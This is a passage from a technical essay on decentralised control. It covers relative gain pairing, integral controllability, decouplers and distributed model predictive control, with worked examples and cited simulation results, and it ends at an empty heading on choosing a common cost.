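In the constructed example, the whole system is unstable when both speeds are positive. With k₂ = −0.5 it is stable, but the agent's loop is unstable by itself. Controller 1 also has a relative gain of −1/3, but its loop is stable by itself, so the theorem implies that switching off controller 1 here makes the system unstable.

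Engineers sometimes accept a negative pairing. They can still get a stable plant by tuning the loops one after another, usually starting with the fastest. The book's advice is then to keep the loops in service. Even then, performance can suffer, because an actuator with a negative relative gain often moves its variable the wrong way before the other loops reverse it.

Bland (2014), in *Expected Problems When Pairing on Negative RGA-elements*, simulated a distillation column where such a pairing is tempting. The flow of vapour from the boiler at the bottom tended to reach its maximum, so the operators used the flow of liquid returning to the top to control the more valuable bottom product. When the column later ran with less feed, they also wanted to control the top product, and only the vapour flow was left for it. This pairing has a relative gain of −34.1, compared with 35.1 for the alternative.

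With both controllers on, the two products reached their targets, although the top one took a long time and first moved the wrong way. When Bland then switched the bottom controller to manual, the top controller failed. The same test on the positive pairing left the top product on target. Bland concludes that engineers should avoid negative pairings if they can, but that one may be worth using when its actuators respond considerably faster. Bland used conventional controllers and tuned them by a standard rule, so the simulation supports the theorem but does not show what a trained agent would learn.

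### Evidence from learned controllers

No experiment with trained agents seems to have demonstrated the sign reversal. Some researchers in learned control expect separate agents to cope well with the loss of a partner. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) argues that agents which rely only on local measurements degrade more gracefully than a central controller. For example, if one traffic light fails, those at neighbouring junctions can keep working. This argument is reasonable if each agent's actions have roughly the same effect with or without the others, but it does not hold for an agent whose gain changes sign.

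*Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test that did remove a partner. Three drones, each with a learned policy, carried one load on cables. When the experimenters turned off one drone in flight, the other two kept control of the load. A policy that used the states of all the drones failed in the same conditions. The result is encouraging for agents that do not depend on one another's data, but the experimenters were not testing a pairing with a negative relative gain, and nothing suggests that a drone's effect on the load reversed when its partner stopped.

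In the benchmark by Shu and colleagues, a language model proposed settings for two controllers on a four-tank plant, and a numerical optimiser then refined them. The refinement improved the score from 16.9 to 12.0 (lower is better) and gave one loop a small negative integral setting. Shu and colleagues describe this as an unintuitive form of coordination that tuning each loop separately could not produce.

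Theory suggests that the system may be unstable despite its score. A loop whose integral action has the wrong sign is unstable by itself. Because the pairing has a positive relative gain, one wrong sign also makes the two loops unstable together. Each simulated run lasted only 400 seconds, and with a small setting the drift may be too slow to affect the score much in that time. This is only a prediction, because the plant is nonlinear and the pumps have limits. A longer run and a run with one loop off would test it.

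### Staying stable when others slow down or drop out

Decentralised integral controllability (DIC) rules out such hidden failures. A pairing has DIC if engineers can find separate controllers, each with integral action, that keep the plant stable even when any of them are slowed by any amount or switched off. Integrity, a weaker property, requires only that the plant stay stable when controllers are switched fully on or off.

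Skogestad and Morari (1992) stress that DIC depends only on the plant and the pairing, which makes it useful for AI controllers. An owner may retrain an agent to react more cautiously, replace it, or switch it off for maintenance, and its actuator may saturate. In terms of the definition, each of these either slows a loop or opens it. Engineers can check for DIC before any agent exists, and they need not recheck it after each retraining as long as the plant's gains stay the same.

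However, DIC means only that suitable controllers exist, so a particular agent can still destabilise the plant if it reacts too fast. The definition covers loops that get slower, but not updates that make an agent more aggressive. It also assumes that each controller has integral action and pushes in the right direction.

In Skogestad and Morari's three-loop example, the plant with the index of 0.48 is stable with controller strengths of 0.1, 1 and 0.1. Slowing all three controllers by the same factor keeps it stable, but slowing only the middle one, from 1 to 0.1, makes it unstable. A single operator who owned all three could follow a rule to slow them together. Three separate owners could not rely on that, and an owner who slowed one controller would probably think it was safe.

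How hard it is to check for DIC depends on the number of loops. With two loops, a pairing has DIC if and only if its steady-state relative gain is positive. The shower with its valves swapped has a relative gain of 0.4, so it has DIC, although it needs gentle controllers.

For three loops, if a pairing's relative gains are positive both in the whole plant and in every pair of loops, the square roots of the three relative gains must also add up to at least 1. In the cracker they add up to about 3.6, so the pairing passes this test. For four or more loops, the relative gains alone are not enough to judge a pairing, because they compare loops that are fully on with loops that are fully off and leave out the speeds in between.

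Some plants have no pairing in which every relative gain is positive. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives a three-loop example in which variables 1 and 3 each have a positive relative gain only with actuator 3, so whichever one doesn't get that actuator has a negative relative gain. Engineers then have to guarantee that certain loops stay on, or use one controller that moves several actuators together.

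For a plant that is unstable without control, the sign rules can reverse. Such a plant can never have DIC, because switching off every loop leaves it unstable, but engineers may still want it to stay stable when it loses some of them. Hovd and Skogestad study a chemical reactor with one unstable mode and three loops, and show that integrity here requires negative relative gains. The pairing that meets this condition stays stable with any one, two or three loops running. But it is slow, with a time constant of about 10,000 minutes, or a week, in the worst direction. The usual pairing, with positive relative gains, performs better but loses integrity. Hovd and Skogestad think engineers would probably choose it anyway.

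### Any mix of speeds

DIC concerns whether controllers that work still work when they are slowed down. A gain matrix G has the related property of D-stability if the errors die out under K·G for all positive speeds in K, however unequal. In the constructed example, the errors don't die out at any speeds with the original matrix, [1, 2; 2, 1], but they do at all speeds with the crossed one, [2, 1; 1, 2]. Economists worked on this property as early as the 1950s, and control engineers use it because separate controllers can run at unrelated speeds.

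A small change in the gains can destroy D-stability, as Casasanta and Simpson-Porco (2026) point out in *A Lyapunov Characterization of Robust D-Stability with Application to Decentralized Integral Control*. In the notation used here, their example is G = [0, −1; 1, 2]. Actuator 1 has no direct effect on its own variable, and the matrix is D-stable. If the zero becomes −0.01, the pair becomes unstable once controller 1 runs more than 200 times as fast as controller 2. Nobody measures gains exactly, so the useful property is robust D-stability, meaning D-stability that survives small changes in the gains.

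Casasanta and Simpson-Porco prove that if a stable, linear plant has robust D-stability, there is a speed limit below which the owners can connect and disconnect their integral loops in any order and tune each one as they like. This is close to what independent owners need, because they would only have to agree on the pairing and the speed limit. However, the proof does not give a usable value for the limit, which depends on a bound whose relation to the gain matrix is, in their words, "not well understood". They plan to extend the work to nonlinear plants and to controllers that optimise an objective while they run, which would bring it closer to learned agents.

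### More actuators than variables

When a plant has more actuators than controlled variables, as many aircraft and robots do, a one-to-one pairing leaves some actuators idle that could be useful if another fails. In *Feasible Pairings for Decentralized Integral Controllability of Non-Square Systems*, Tong and Su (2026) therefore extend D-stability to such plants. They assign each variable a group of actuators and ask whether the plant stays stable when any actuator in any group slows down or stops.

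The method breaks the problem into square ones by picking one actuator from each group and writing down the gain matrix for each possible selection. With groups of 3, 2 and 3 actuators, there are 18 matrices to check.

One good selection of actuators is not enough, as a constructed example shows. The example starts with the crossed pairing from before, with gains [2, 1; 1, 2], and adds a spare actuator to the group for variable 1. The spare raises variable 1 by 1 and variable 2 by 3. The plant is stable while the original actuator provides most of the control action. If the original fails and the spare takes over, the gain matrix becomes [1, 1; 3, 2]. Its determinant is −1, so the plant becomes unstable.

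Tong and Su prove that the plant is D-stable in their extended sense if each of these square matrices passes a stricter test called Volterra-Lyapunov stability. A matrix M passes if there is a diagonal matrix D with positive diagonal entries for which M·D + D·Mᵀ is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive. The test is not necessary for D-stability, so a plant that fails it may still be D-stable. They list finding a necessary and sufficient condition as an open problem.

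Tong and Su also present the result as relevant to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together. Their actions often produce one shared reward, so the environment also turns many inputs into few outputs. The resemblance is limited because agents try to maximize a reward, whereas the theorem concerns variables that controllers hold at a target. The proof assumes a linear plant and slow integral controllers with fixed settings, and Tong and Su do not test it on trained agents. The theorem would cover agents that behave like such controllers near their targets, but this would have to be checked for each policy.

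## Can the interaction be cancelled?

Even the best pairing usually leaves some interaction. Engineers can try to cancel it with a decoupler, a correction applied between the controllers and the actuators. When one controller moves its actuator, the decoupler also moves the other actuator, just far enough to keep the other variable from changing.

### How a decoupler works

If actuator 2 moves by one unit, variable 1 changes by g₁₂. Moving actuator 1 by −g₁₂/g₁₁ at the same time changes variable 1 by −g₁₂, so the two effects cancel. Likewise, each unit of movement in actuator 1 calls for −g₂₁/g₂₂ units in actuator 2. Write v₁ and v₂ for the movements that the controllers request, and u₁ and u₂ for the movements that the actuators make:

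u₁ = v₁ − (g₁₂/g₁₁) · u₂

u₂ = v₂ − (g₂₁/g₂₂) · u₁

The plant equations then reduce to y₁ = g₁₁·v₁ and y₂ = g₂₂·v₂. Each controller affects only its own output, through the same plant gain as if the other loop were off.

In the shower, the flow controller has the hot valve and the temperature controller has the cold one. The decoupler removes a litre of hot water for every litre of cold added, and adds two-thirds of a litre of cold for every extra litre of hot. When the bather raises the flow target from 10 to 11 litres a minute, the flow controller's output rises by one litre of hot water a minute. After the decoupler's corrections, the change settles at 0.6 litres more hot and 0.4 litres more cold. Without the decoupler, the two controllers reached the same point only after several rounds of oscillation. A single-lever mixer tap does much the same mechanically, because lifting the lever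 changes the flow and turning it changes the temperature.

Bernhardsson and Åström call this form inverted decoupling. The conventional form calculates the corrections from the requested movements, v₁ and v₂, instead of the actual ones. It works poorly under saturation and manual operation because it keeps correcting for movements that the other actuator never made. The inverted form avoids this, but its two corrections form a feedback loop that can become unstable.

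A static decoupler uses only the steady-state gains. *Interaction* shows that this is enough if the loops are slow, because the remaining coupling shrinks in proportion to the signals' frequency. A dynamic decoupler also accounts for timing. In a well-known model of a distillation column, actuator 2 takes 3 minutes to start affecting variable 1, and actuator 1 takes only 1 minute. The correction to actuator 1 therefore waits 2 minutes and then moves 1.48 units for each unit of actuator 2. (Bernhardsson and Åström's slides print 0.68, the inverse ratio.) If the delays were reversed, the correction would have to start before the movement it corrects. In such cases, engineers delay that movement or try another pairing.

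Decouplers work well when the gains are known and steady. *Hands-On Beyond Classrooms* (2026) describes a course in which students design them for a take-home kit with two heaters. In its example, changing one target temperature leaves the other temperature unaffected. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026) uses a decoupler in a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. Changing the current in one coil induces a voltage in the others. The decoupler uses a table of these effects to turn the desired currents into power supply voltages, and only a little coupling remains between two of the coils. The effects hardly drift because they depend mainly on the size and position of the coils.

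Even with a perfect model, there are limits to cancelling the interaction. *Interaction* applies a static decoupler to its plant with a relative gain of 3. Variable 1 then moves the wrong way at first whenever its controller acts, so that controller has to be slow. The chapter lowers the integral settings, which were 2 in both loops, to 0.34 and 0.23.

### A column that defeats the decoupler

Small errors matter most when two large effects have to cancel almost completely. *Multivariable Feedback Control* shows this with a distillation column that has the same relative gains as the one Bland simulated. One actuator sets the reflux, which is the flow of liquid returning to the top, and the other sets the boilup, which is the flow of vapour from the boiler. The controlled variables are the compositions of the top and bottom products. The gain matrix is

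G = [87.8, −86.4; 108.2, −109.6].

Reflux and boilup have nearly equal and opposite effects, which gives a relative gain of 35.1. To raise the top composition by one unit without changing the bottom, a decoupler has to raise the reflux by 0.399 and the boilup by 0.394. The reflux increase alone would raise the top composition by 35.1 units, and the boilup increase alone would lower it by 34.1.

Multiplying any one gain by 1 − 1/λ, where λ is its relative gain, makes the matrix singular, so it has no inverse. Here, a 2.8% decrease in the size of 87.8 or −109.6 is enough, as is a 2.9% increase in the size of −86.4 or 108.2. If the first gain were 85.3 instead of 87.8, either actuator would move the bottom composition 1.27 times as far as the top one, and no combination of the two could move one product alone. The decoupler would need infinitely large movements. The book adds that an error in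 only one gain may not occur in practice, because the same physics links all four.

Actuators always have some error, however, and the book treats 20% as typical for process control. Suppose the reflux moves 20% further than requested and the boilup 20% less. The same request then raises the top composition by 14.8 units and the bottom by 17.3, instead of 1 and 0. Feedback corrects this, but slowly. In the book's simulation, where the target changes gradually, both compositions reach about 2.5 before they settle. Skogestad, Morari and Doyle changed the target in one step in *Robust Control of Ill-Conditioned Plants* (1988), and both reached about 6.

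The column stays stable in these simulations, but if the measurements have errors too, it can become unstable once all the errors reach 12%. The numbers also imply that with the 20% errors and controller 1 switched off, controller 2 works on a gain of −12.8 instead of 1, so it runs away if it has integral action. Separate loops without a decoupler don't have this problem, because an error in the size of an actuator's movement cannot reverse the sign of their gains.

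The book advises against using decouplers on plants with large relative gains. It also suggests cancelling only one of the two cross effects, which breaks the hidden loop and avoids most of the difficulties. That would not be enough for this column, because if the decoupler cancels only controller 2's effect on variable 1, the same 20% errors still reverse controller 2's gain when controller 1 is off.

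Skogestad and colleagues also simulated two ordinary controllers with no decoupler. The actuator errors hardly affected them, but they were sluggish. An error in the easiest direction shrinks with a time constant of 0.21 minutes, compared with 30 minutes in the hardest direction.

Changing the actuators helped much more. When the first controller set the flow of top product instead of the reflux, a decoupler kept working well despite 20% errors. The relative gains of that arrangement are 0.45 and 0.55, which is still strong interaction by the usual measure, but the arrangement doesn't require two large effects to cancel.

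### Does the column prove the rule?

Gjøsæter and Foss, in *On the Use of Diagonal Control vs. Decoupling for Ill-Conditioned Processes*, argue that it does not. The simple model assumes every response has the same speed, so the relative gain is 35.1 for fast and slow changes alike. In a real column, liquid takes time to flow down, and the relative gain falls as changes get faster. Gjøsæter and Foss used a model that includes this lag and has the same steady-state gains.

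Both papers compute a worst-case score, which is below 1 if the controllers meet a set accuracy standard for every allowed actuator error. They use the same standard and the same allowed errors (20% for slow changes and more for fast ones), so the scores can be compared.

| Model of the column | Two separate loops | Decoupler | Best single controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response equally fast (Skogestad and colleagues) | 1.34 | 3.3 | 1.06 |
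| With the liquid lag (Gjøsæter and Foss) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

With the lag included, the decoupler is about as good as separate loops in the worst case and clearly better when the model is exact. It loses this advantage when the loops have to be slow. When Gjøsæter and Foss allowed delays of up to 6 minutes instead of 1, and relaxed the standard to match, the decoupler scored 1.12, worse than the separate loops' 1.0.

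Skogestad and Morari (1988), in *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column*, ran a more realistic study that included the column's nonlinearity and found a steady-state decoupler unacceptable when the actuators had errors. This is compatible with the more favourable result of Gjøsæter and Foss, who used a dynamic decoupler and fast loops. A large steady-state relative gain is therefore a reason for caution about decoupling, but does not rule it out. Even so, two owners have little reason to link their controllers if the decoupler performs only as well as separate loops in the worst case.

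### What a decoupler asks of separately trained agents

Someone has to know all four gains and keep them up to date. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives the cost of obtaining and maintaining such a model as a main reason why industry splits control among simple controllers. The decoupler is also separate from both agents and moves actuator 1 in response to controller 2. If the agents have different owners, each owner has to let the other's agent move its equipment.

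Adding a decoupler can also change the plant that an agent was trained on, depending on the decoupler's form. The inverted form gives agent 1 the gain g₁₁, the same as in training with the other loop off. The conventional form gives it g₁₁/λ₁₁, the same as in training while an integral controller holds the other variable on target. These gains differ by a factor of 1.67 in the shower and 35 in the column. If an agent trained on the column with the other loop off and then received a conventional decoupler, its actuator would have only 1/35 of the effect it had in training.

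A decoupler has to account for any difference in delay as well as the steady-state gain. An agent that reads the position of its own actuator will see it move without having commanded it, which never happened in training. An agent that reads both variables may respond to the other agent's errors, and the decoupler cannot cancel that response. The owners therefore have to retest each agent after installing a decoupler and whenever someone updates it.

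A decoupler can be learned. *Active Noise Control Method Using Time Domain Neural Networks for Path Decoupling* (2025) proposes one for systems that reduce noise by playing an opposing sound. With several loudspeakers and microphones, each loudspeaker also reaches the other channels' microphones, and if one channel diverges it can destabilise the rest. Linear corrections cannot fully undo a room's echoes, so the method uses a neural network trained to reverse both the echoes and the crosstalk. A conventional adaptive algorithm then tracks the incoming noise. The network replaces the formula for the decoupler, but training it still requires data on the whole system. Nobody seems to have tested a learned decoupler between agents trained by different developers.

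### Separating the speeds

Engineers can also leave the coupling in place and make one loop much faster than the other. The fast loop then easily corrects for the slow loop's gradual movements. It is nearly always on target at the slow loop's timescale, so the fast loop's exact settings hardly affect the slow one. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives a factor of five in response time as a typical minimum. Chemical plants are organised this way at every level. The basic loops act within seconds, the supervisory controllers that set their targets act within minutes, the optimisation of a unit takes about an hour, and scheduling covers weeks.

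For two coupled loops, the slow controller acts on a gain of g₁₁/λ₁₁, regardless of the fast controller's exact tuning. An agent could therefore train on that gain without a copy of the fast controller. However, errors in the slow variable last longer. If the fast loop drops out, the gain also jumps back to g₁₁, and it changes sign if the relative gain λ₁₁ is negative.

A neural network has no speed setting, but its owner can limit how often it acts. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes agents that adjust the settings of an ordinary controller in a building's heating or cooling system and never move an actuator themselves. They adjust those settings within limits that an engineer would impose, and only after collecting many readings from the controller. If two such agents worked on coupled loops, each would still change the plant that the other has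 to control, but slowly.

### Slowing the loops down

Detuning, or making controllers weaker than they would be if they ran alone, needs no new equipment. For the column with the 3-minute delay, *Interaction* combines a static decoupler with separately tuned controllers and finds that too much coupling remains. It then cuts the integral settings to a quarter of their original values and the proportional settings to half. This reduces the interaction considerably but quadruples the accumulated error after a disturbance.

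The leftover interaction is hard to reduce when the loops have separate owners. By the chapter's estimate, the disturbance that loop 1 receives is proportional to the integral setting of controller 2, so the owner of controller 2 would have to slow that loop down and accept worse control of it for the benefit of variable 1. In this column, the estimate is 5.8 for the effect of loop 2 on loop 1 and 1.3 for the reverse, although loop 2 was already the slower of the two.

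### Adding a measurement and an inner loop

An inner loop can sometimes remove the coupling. In the pressurised vessel, the vapour valve affects the liquid level because a higher pressure pushes more liquid through the liquid valve. *Multivariable Feedback Control* recommends adding a flow meter and a fast controller that holds the liquid flow at a requested value. The level controller then requests a flow instead of a valve position, and the pressure no longer affects the level. This makes the gain g₁₂ zero, so the obvious pairing is clearly the best. An agent could use the flow request as its actuator without knowing anything about the other agent, though the liquid flow still disturbs the pressure.

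Wolff and Skogestad apply the same idea to distillation. Composition measurements are slow or missing, but temperature sensors are cheap and quick, so they use inner temperature loops, which reduce both the interaction and the effect of disturbances. In the tokamak, the controllers for plasma current and radial position performed noticeably worse together than alone, and adding damping to them removed much of the difference. *Decentralized Motion and Resonant Damping Control for High-Bandwidth and Cross-Coupling Reduction* (2026) adds a damping loop to each axis of a stage that positions objects to within nanometres. Its equations show that the two damping loops divide the effect of each axis on the other by the same factor, although neither loop measures the other axis.

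The wrong inner loop can make things worse. *Multivariable Feedback Control* gives a case in which a disturbance raises both the inner and the outer variable by 1. The inner actuator has a gain of only −0.1 on its own variable, so it has to move by 10 to cancel the disturbance there. That movement adds 10 to the outer variable, which ends up 11 units off target instead of 1. (The book prints 9, which would fit a gain of +0.1.)

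### Giving coupled variables to one controller

A single controller that reads both variables and moves both actuators can always do at least as well as two separate controllers if its model is good enough. Its advantage over separate loops is modest in the table above. The best single controller for the simple column compensates for only part of the difference between the easy and hard directions, which makes it less sensitive to actuator errors than a full decoupler.

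Merging controllers does not require a single controller for the whole plant. Bernhardsson and Åström note that an autopilot usually has one part for pitch and another for roll and yaw, which an aircraft has to coordinate in a turn. For two motors on one shaft, merging the integral action is enough. One integrating controller sets the total torque and divides it between the motors in a fixed ratio, and each motor keeps its own proportional controller.

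Another compromise is to tune the two controllers together. On the hardest four-tank plant in the benchmark by Shu and colleagues, the language model and the optimiser that refined its proposal both gave the loops very unequal proportional settings, about 200 to 290 for one and about 10 for the other. The first loop therefore did most of the controlling, and the second made small adjustments. The controllers still ran separately, but whoever tuned them needed the measured gains of the whole plant and permission to change both.

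## Is it enough for controllers to tell each other their plans?

Owners who do not want to merge their controllers or tune them together could instead let them exchange information, such as the moves each is about to make. A controller that calculates several moves ahead can share its plan, but a proportional controller has none because it only reacts to the latest reading.

### Controllers that plan ahead

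In model predictive control (MPC), the controller uses a model of the plant at every time step to predict how the controlled variables would respond to different sequences of future actuator moves. It picks the sequence that minimizes an objective, usually the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty for using the actuators. It applies only the first move, then takes new readings and plans again. Rawlings and Stewart (2007), in *Coordinating Multiple Optimization-Based Controllers*, write that MPC had by then largely replaced simple loops on the most economically important process units. Each of these controllers usually covers only one or a few units, so the units can still interfere with one another.

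*Distributed Model Predictive Control* (Venkat, 2006) simulates two linked styrene plants to show how much worse separate controllers can perform than a single one. The first plant sends part of its polymer to the second, which returns unreacted material. Each plant has an MPC controller with a model of that plant only. When the target temperatures of the two reactors are lowered by 10 °C and 5 °C, the reactors take more than 50 hours to settle. A single MPC controller for both plants settles them in about 7 hours, and the separate controllers' control cost is 85 times that of the single controller.

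Rawlings and Stewart compare four designs for such plants.

| Design | Model in each controller | Cost that each controller minimises | Plans exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | whole plant | whole plant's | none, as there is only one controller |
| Decentralised | own unit | own unit's | no |
| Sharing plans | own unit and the effects of the others on it | own unit's | yes |
| Cooperative | own unit and all effects between units | whole plant's | yes |

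In the last two designs, the controllers exchange plans before they move any actuator. Each one calculates its best plan, assuming the others will keep to the plans they last sent. It then shifts its own plan part of the way towards that best plan and sends the result. This repeats until the plans stop changing or the time step runs out, and then every controller applies the first move of its latest plan.

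### What the simulations found

Venkat simulated all four designs on three plants, and Rawlings and Stewart collected the results. The cost combines errors and actuator use, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Design | Distillation column | Two reactors and a separator | Three units, each unstable without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 1.72 | 2.00 | 1.78 |
| Decentralised | unstable | unstable | 3.53 |
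| Sharing plans | unstable | unstable | 3.53 |
| Cooperative, 1 exchange | 6.35 | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| Cooperative, 10 exchanges | 1.74 | 2.01 | 1.80 |

Sharing plans did not stabilise either of the first two plants, and on the third it left the cost at about twice that of central control. The cooperative design was stable everywhere, even after one exchange. (In Venkat's thesis, the 1.80 for the third plant comes after five exchanges, although the 2007 table lists it under ten.)

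The distillation column is a harsh test. Venkat gave each controller the actuator that the relative gain array would have assigned to the other, because physical constraints sometimes rule out the better pairing. The thesis mentions no such handicap for the second plant, where each of three controllers ran one vessel with its own flows and its own heating or cooling. The test raised the target level in the second reactor by 42%. When the controllers only shared their plans, the feed to that reactor kept switching between its upper and lower limits. In the cooperative design, the feed went to its upper limit and stayed there for a while. The other two controllers helped to fill the second reactor, as the first reactor's controller increased its own feed and the separator's controller later increased the recycle flow.

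*Distributed MPC Strategies with Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control* (Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues, 2006) makes the same comparison on a simulated power network of four areas connected in a row by power lines. Each area's controller adjusts its generation to keep the local frequency and the flow on the connecting lines at their targets. In the test, demand rises by 25% in area 2 and falls by 25% in area 3 at the same moment. When the controllers shared plans but kept their own objectives, the generation settings in areas 2 and 3 jumped repeatedly between their limits, and the network was unstable. The cooperative design was stable, and its control cost was 26% above that of central control after one exchange of plans and 3.7% above it after five.

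Sharing plans does not always fail. In a power network with only two areas, it kept the system stable with a control cost 18% higher than central control's, while the control cost of power companies' conventional generation control was almost three times that of central control. When one area of a two-area network could also adjust the line connecting them, controllers that shared plans still kept the system stable but took nearly 400 seconds to absorb a rise in demand, compared with less than 80 for the cooperative design.

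The controllers failed because each optimized its own objective, not because they lacked knowledge of the plant. Rawlings and Stewart stress that all of them had complete information about the effects of the others' actions, and the simulated plants matched their models exactly.

### Plans that never settle

If plans converge under the third design, they converge to a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own plan. A central controller would choose a Pareto optimum, a set of plans in which no agent's cost can fall without another's rising. Rawlings and Stewart describe three cases. In the first, the equilibrium is close to this optimum, and sharing plans works. In the second, the plans converge to an equilibrium far from the optimum. In the third, the equilibrium is close to the optimum, but the plans move away from the equilibrium.

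The constructed plant from the section on pairing, G = [1, 2; 2, 1], is an example of the third case. Its relative gain is −1/3. Suppose both targets are 1, each agent looks only one step ahead, and neither penalises actuator movement. Agent 1 minimises (y₁ − 1)², where y₁ = u₁ + 2·u₂, so its best reply to a planned u₂ is u₁ = 1 − 2·u₂. Similarly, agent 2's best reply to u₁ is u₂ = 1 − 2·u₁. When both plan 1/3, both variables are exactly on target, so this is a Nash equilibrium and a Pareto optimum. But if both start at 0 and switch to their best replies at every exchange, they never reach it.

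| Exchange | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own costs, original pairing | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −5 | 11 |
| Own costs, actuators swapped | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Common cost, original pairing | 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

In the first row, the distance from 1/3 doubles at every exchange. Over two exchanges it is multiplied by g₁₂·g₂₁/(g₁₁·g₂₂), which is 4 here and equals 1 − 1/λ for any relative gain λ. Plans of this kind therefore converge only if λ is above 0.5. This is the same condition as for the turn-taking controllers in the shower, because the agents make the same moves in their calculations instead of on the plant. Swapping the actuators raises the relative gain to 4/3, so the plans converge.

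Shifting each plan only part of the way towards the best reply doesn't solve the problem. If both agents move halfway at each exchange, their plans converge only if they start exactly equal. Otherwise, the difference between them grows by 50% each time, so a difference of 0.01 exceeds 0.5 after ten exchanges.

In the second of the three cases, the plans converge, but to a worse outcome than the agents could reach together. A penalty on actuator use can cause this. Suppose each agent adds 1.5·u² to its cost. The best reply to a plan u becomes (1 − 2u)/2.5, and the plans settle at 0.22. Both variables then stop at 0.67 instead of 1, and each agent's cost is 0.185. If both planned 0.29, the variables would reach 0.86 and each agent's cost would be 0.143. But the agents cannot stay there, because each could lower its own cost by moving less while the other kept its plan.

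### One cost for everyone

In the cooperative design, both agents minimise (y₁ − 1)² + (y₂ − 1)². Agent 1 now counts the error that its actuator causes in y₂. Setting the derivative with respect to u₁ to zero gives

(u₁ + 2·u₂ − 1) + 2·(2·u₁ + u₂ − 1) = 0,

so the best reply is u₁ = (3 − 4·u₂)/5, and agent 2's is the same with the subscripts exchanged. The distance from 1/3 shrinks to 0.8 of its size at every exchange, as the last row of the table shows. The plant, the pairing and the exchanged information are the same as in the first row, and only the cost is different.

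Venkat proves that this holds much more generally. If one agent switches to its best plan while the others keep theirs, the common cost cannot rise. The new joint plan is a weighted average of the joint plans that these single switches produce. Because the cost is convex, the cost of an average is never higher than the average of the costs, so no exchange can raise the common cost. At the next time step, the agents start from the unused part of the previous plan, whose remaining cost is lower. The cost therefore keeps falling as the plant runs, which makes the plant stable even if the agents stop after a single exchange at each step. With enough exchanges, they reach the central controller's solution.

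The proof assumes linear models that match the plant and limits that apply to each agent separately. If agents share a limit, such as a total steam supply, the plant stays stable, but Rawlings and Stewart know of no bound on how far the result may be from the optimum. They also list robustness to model errors as an open problem. *Partitioning techniques for non-centralized predictive control*, a later paper, reports that distributed MPC on linear plants can perform nearly as well as a central controller with much less computing time, including on networks where a central controller would be too slow.

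### Owners who keep their costs and models private

Every cooperative agent needs the other units' models and cost functions. One company can supply these to all its controllers, but separate companies may treat them as trade secrets. *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (2026) assumes that self-interested agents will not disclose their models, their cost functions or even their predicted movements.

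Guessing is risky. *Stability Despite Misalignment* (2026) gives an example with one variable, x, that two agents control:

x(next) = 0.8·x + u₁ + u₂.

Without control, x returns to zero. Each agent knows its own cost, guesses the other's incorrectly, and plans three steps ahead, assuming both will play the resulting equilibrium. The plant would be stable if both agents used agent 1's view of the game, or if both used agent 2's, and an existing mathematical test certifies each view. But when each agent uses its own view, zero becomes unstable and x settles near 309 or −309, where each agent predicts that the other's actuator is at its limit of ±50. Certifying each controller's planning model therefore does not guarantee that the system is stable when the two controllers run together.

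*Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* (Tatarenko and Bemporad, 2026) describes a method that lets the agents keep their own objectives and corrects their plans afterwards. At every time step, the agents' plans reach their Nash equilibrium. A filter then checks whether the first moves would bring the plant closer to its resting point by a set fraction, and if not, it substitutes the nearest set of plans that would. Such plans always exist, because the plant is stable without control and the agents can hold their actuators at the resting values. In a simulation with three agents, the equilibrium alone would have moved the plant away from its resting point at first. The filter corrected the plans during the first six time steps, by amounts that shrank from 0.50 to 0.03 on actuators with a range of ±1, and made no changes after that.

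Tatarenko and Bemporad also prove that the agents' incentive to depart from the corrected plans goes to zero as the plant settles. The method suits owners who will not adopt a common objective, but someone still has to collect all the plans, hold a model of the whole plant and have the authority to overrule an agent. It does not yet cover plants that are unstable without control, or limits on the controlled variables.

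### Fewer messages

In the basic cooperative design, every agent communicates with every other agent, possibly many times per time step. Rawlings and Stewart expect that lost or late plans could destabilise the plant, and they suggest the plant's old decentralised controllers as a possible backup. This backup would not have worked for the distillation column or the reactors in their table, where decentralised MPC was unstable. A backup would need a pairing and settings that keep the plant stable without communication.

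Controllers can communicate less by talking only to their neighbours. Material in a chemical plant mostly flows from one unit to the next, so unit 1 affects unit 4 only through units 2 and 3. Each controller then needs only the predicted states of the units just upstream and the planned moves of those just downstream. Recycle streams complicate this because they let a downstream unit affect an upstream one. Rawlings and Stewart propose full communication among the units inside a recycle loop and neighbour-only communication elsewhere. They leave open how to find these loops in a complicated plant. If a stream recycles from the last unit to the first, every unit is inside a loop, and their proposal would require full communication across the whole plant.

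Another way is to let one agent re-plan at a time while the others continue with their last plans, as in *Cooperative distributed MPC of linear systems with coupled constraints* (Trodden and Richards, 2013). The re-planning agent also works out hypothetical plans for some of the others, to see what its own choice would leave them, but never sends these. In the paper's example, six identical units have to return from 10 to 0 and share a limit on their total movement. When each agent considered only itself, the first one to plan could take the whole allowance, and the total cost was 12.02% above that of central control. Considering one other agent cut the excess to 4.25%, and considering all five others cut it to 0.04%.

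Because the old plans stay valid together, a failed agent or link does not make the others exceed a shared limit. However, these units interact only through that limit, not through the physics of the plant. When the physical interaction is strong, taking turns alone does not help. In the constructed example, agents that take turns but each keep their own objective produce the successive plans 1, −1, 3 and −5.

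Turn-taking also becomes slow with many agents. *Stability and Robustness of Distributed Suboptimal Model Predictive Control* (Belgioioso, Liao-McPherson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 1,000 agents taking turns to act. In the method proposed there, all agents plan at once, and a coordinator adds up their use of the shared limits and broadcasts a penalty for using each one. The agents make a fixed number of exchanges per time step, starting from the previous step's result. Belgioioso and colleagues prove that some finite number of exchanges is enough for stability, but leave the exact number for later work. In a simulation with three robots, one exchange per step was enough. Agents do not have to reveal their objectives to one another, but the method again covers only units that share limits and do not otherwise affect one another.

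### Who chooses the common cost?

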